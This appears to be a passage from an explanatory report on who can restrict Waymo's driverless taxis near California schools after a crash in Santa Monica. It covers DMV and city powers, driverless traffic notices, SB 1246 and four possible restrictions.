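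NHTSA would also need the same number for human drivers, and nobody seems to have it. Police records show where drivers hit children, but not how many drivers passed the same school without hitting anyone. The hourly traffic data that Scanlon and colleagues used could probably provide a rough estimate for a sample of streets.

Even with both counts, injuries near schools are too rare for an early answer. Hard braking for a child must be far more common, so a few months of those events from Waymo's logs would be better evidence of how cautious the cars are than several years of crash reports.

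## Who can restrict driverless cars near schools

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can order Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off time or to drive past them more slowly, but Santa Monica cannot. The DMV gained this power in April 2026, three months after the crash.

### Two state permits

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run a driverless taxi service in California. The DMV decides whether the cars may use public roads without a human driver. The statute requires the cars to be safe to operate and the company to have met all the DMV's requirements, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. If the CPUC alone suspended Waymo, the rides would stop but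 the cars could still drive empty, as the one in Santa Monica was doing when it hit the girl.

Before April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists only two companies that the DMV had acted against, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. After the Santa Monica crash, the DMV again had to choose between asking a company to limit its cars and shutting it down.

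California's new regulations took effect in stages from 28 April. They allow the California DMV to limit a company's fleet size, area, types of road and hours of operation, or to require a human in the car. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says it can also limit speed. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

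The DMV used these powers on 11 November, when it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit without suspending it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. A DMV spokesman told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that restrictions imposed after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. After the November order, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

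Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that its cars did not hit anything, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). So the DMV does not need an injury before it restricts driverless cars on a type of road. But it called the freeway problem an "imminent hazard" because it kept recurring. One collision outside a school, with minor injuries, is a weaker basis for an order, and the known school bus violations happened in Texas and Georgia. The car's speed data could strengthen the case if they show that Waymo's cars routinely pass school queues without slowing down.

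Under federal law, a state cannot set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal safety standard already covers, unless the two are identical. But states keep their power over traffic rules and permits, so a rule about where and when driverless cars may drive is more likely to survive a legal challenge than one about how the software must recognise a child.

### What cities can do

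Traffic rules are largely uniform across California, and a city can add its own only where state law allows. Santa Monica can lower the speed limit beside a school, change the parking and loading rules at the kerb, and move a crossing guard, but these measures apply to every driver. Waymo does not operate under a city permit that Santa Monica could withdraw.

Cities have therefore had to ask the state for help. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's application to run a commercial service throughout the city, but the CPUC approved it that August. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, as reported in Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Local transport officials renewed the call in November after the freeway order and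 an incident at a trolley station, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

There are good arguments for both city and state control. A city knows which streets fill up with children at 8:30 a.m., which a state agency in Sacramento probably doesn't. But Waymo's Los Angeles service crosses several city boundaries, and separate rules in each city would be hard to follow and could keep the cars out of places where they would make the streets safer.

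Local emergency officials' one direct power over the cars is to send a company an electronic "geofence", a boundary on the map. The company must then direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes, and it may lose its permit if any of them violates the boundary. Police could use this to clear the company's cars from the street after a crash outside a school. But the DMV describes the power as temporary and meant for public safety incidents, so a city that sent the same geofence every school morning would probably exceed it.

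### Tickets without a driver

California police normally ticket the driver for a moving violation, so they had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke the rules. In September 2025, San Bruno police could not cite a Waymo car for an alleged illegal U-turn, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created a substitute, the notice of noncompliance. It works as follows:

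1. An officer sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law and fills in a notice with the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and the place. The notice must confirm that the automated system was engaged.
2. The officer leaves the notice in the car, where the registration papers are kept.
3. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as a clear danger to others.
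4. The DMV can ask the company for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

The Miami Herald and KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* both date these notices from 1 July 2026, when the bill's other main provisions also took effect. The Assembly committee's date of 1 January appears to be a mistake. Santa Monica police therefore could not have issued a notice in January. They would have had little basis for one anyway, since the car was below the speed limit where it hit the girl and no officer is known to have seen it in the 15 mph stretch.

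The notices, which KTVU calls "tickets", carry no fine. The Assembly committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice, or how police could check that a company had passed it on to the DMV. Officers could easily fix the second problem by sending the DMV a copy. The DMV told KTVU that repeated or severe violations could lead to restrictions and eventually to the loss of a permit.

That threat matters much more to Waymo than a fine would. The 25 school bus tickets in Austin, at $300 each, came to $7,500. Another bill, AB 2193, would have sent ordinary citations to the manufacturer, but a committee held it in May, according to CalMatters' *AB 2193* (2026), and the legislative session has since ended. Fines would still have been useful because they would have created a public count of violations and let the company contest each one.

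### What people asked for after the crash

The strongest demand came from the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers. The co-chairs of its California branch, Peter Finn and Victor Mineros, called the federal investigation a "horrifying wake-up call" and asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely. In their statement, quoted in SlashGear's *'Horrifying Wake Up Call'*, they also said the crash reflected technology companies' aim of replacing skilled workers with AI. The union has an obvious interest in keeping robotaxis off the road. Its safety complaint may still be valid, but a statewide shutdown is a very broad response to a problem outside schools. No such suspension was in force in September, when Waymo completed a record number of rides in the state.

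Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets took nearly the opposite view. Leonora Camner told Santa Monica Next that the city needed lower speed limits and traffic calming (street changes that make drivers slow down). She said more Waymo cars, combined with better street design, would make the streets safer for children. Lower speed limits would also slow Waymo's cars immediately if, as the company says, they obey the limits.

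The city had announced no policy change when Santa Monica Next published its article. The school district told the Santa Monica Daily Press that it was in touch with the school and the family. Unlike Austin's district, it does not appear to have asked Waymo to stay away during school hours. The DMV had reviewed the crash with Waymo and said it was working with both federal agencies, but the state does not appear to have restricted driverless cars near schools since then.

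The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on robotaxis on 4 February, less than two weeks after the crash. Senator Edward Markey pressed Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, about the remote staff who advise its cars, and Peña confirmed that some of them work in the Philippines. The question had little bearing on the Santa Monica collision, because the remote agent became involved only afterwards.

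### The law California passed instead

California passed a robotaxi law in 2026, but it deals mainly with blocked streets. The governor signed the law, SB 1246, on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246*. A company whose car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes can face a penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the local authority, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also requires companies to provide someone who can come to the scene and help with a crash or a stranded car.

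The main impetus was a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more and one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, refers to about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

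SB 1246 requires remote drivers to be in the United States. Waymo says its remote staff do not drive the cars, so this rule may not affect its agents in the Philippines. The published summaries of the law contain nothing about schools, and Congress does not appear to have passed any law on driverless cars near schools.

### Four possible restrictions

None of the measures below appears to be compulsory for Waymo in California.

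| Measure | Who could require it |
|---|---|
| No driverless cars beside schools at drop-off and pick-up | The DMV, by limiting area and hours |
| Lower speeds past schools | The DMV for driverless cars, or the city for all traffic within state rules |
| Pick-up and drop-off points away from the school gate | The DMV, probably, by limiting where the cars may go |
| Public release of crash video | Probably nobody without a new law |

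A ban on driverless service near schools during school hours would be easy to check and would prevent collisions like the one in Santa Monica. How much it would disrupt service depends heavily on the distance chosen. In a city of 8.4 square miles, about the size of Santa Monica, 500-foot circles around 20 schools would cover roughly 7% of the area. Quarter-mile circles would cover up to 47%, which would make it hard to run a taxi service in the morning. A ban could also backfire if passengers switched to human drivers, many of whom speed near schools. The evidence so far does not justify a wide ban, but a narrow one would be a reasonable precaution if Waymo could not show that its cars slow down near schools.

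**Lower speeds** are the best of the four options, because they address the most likely mistake in Santa Monica and add a few seconds to each trip. The main objection is that a fixed limit is too low on an empty street and may still be too high beside a line of cars with children getting out. The DMV could set a maximum speed for the half-hour around the school bell and let Waymo's software slow the car further when it detects children. If the city lowered the limit instead, human drivers would have to slow down too, but many would ignore the limit.

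Waymo could move its pick-up points a street or two away from the school by changing its app, without anyone's permission. This would reduce the number of cars at the gate, but a child travelling with a parent would have to walk further and perhaps cross another road, and some disabled passengers need to stop at the door. The cars could also still drive past the school on other trips, so this measure works best together with lower speeds.

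A duty to release video would let outsiders test Waymo's claims. Missy Cummings has called for the footage to be released, and Billy Riggs, who otherwise defended the car, told KQED that Waymo "doesn't have a great track record of being overtly transparent with their data". But releasing video could compromise the child's privacy, and Waymo generally needs the NTSB's permission to release information from an investigation to which it is a party. The DMV can request video after a notice of noncompliance, but it does not have to publish it.

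Better routine data would be more useful than one video. The DMV's new rules require companies to report hard braking, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 m/s with deceleration above 5 m/s² for half a second or more. The Santa Monica car probably braked that hard. But the rule covers only cars with a testing permit on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher, so it excludes Waymo's commercial taxis and nearly every street beside an elementary school. The DMV could extend the rule to commercial taxis and school zones.

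### Whether Waymo has changed anything

Waymo can change its routes, speeds and pick-up points near schools without announcing it. It may have done so since January, but there is no clear public evidence either way.

Pick-up points are the easiest of these to check. Anyone with the app could request a ride to Grant Elementary for 8:15 on a school morning and see where the car offers to stop. Speed is harder to check, but a parent could measure it from the pavement with a radar gun, as the observers in Washington State did. Measuring a few dozen passes at drop-off time would show whether Waymo's cars now slow down beside the queue on 24th Street.
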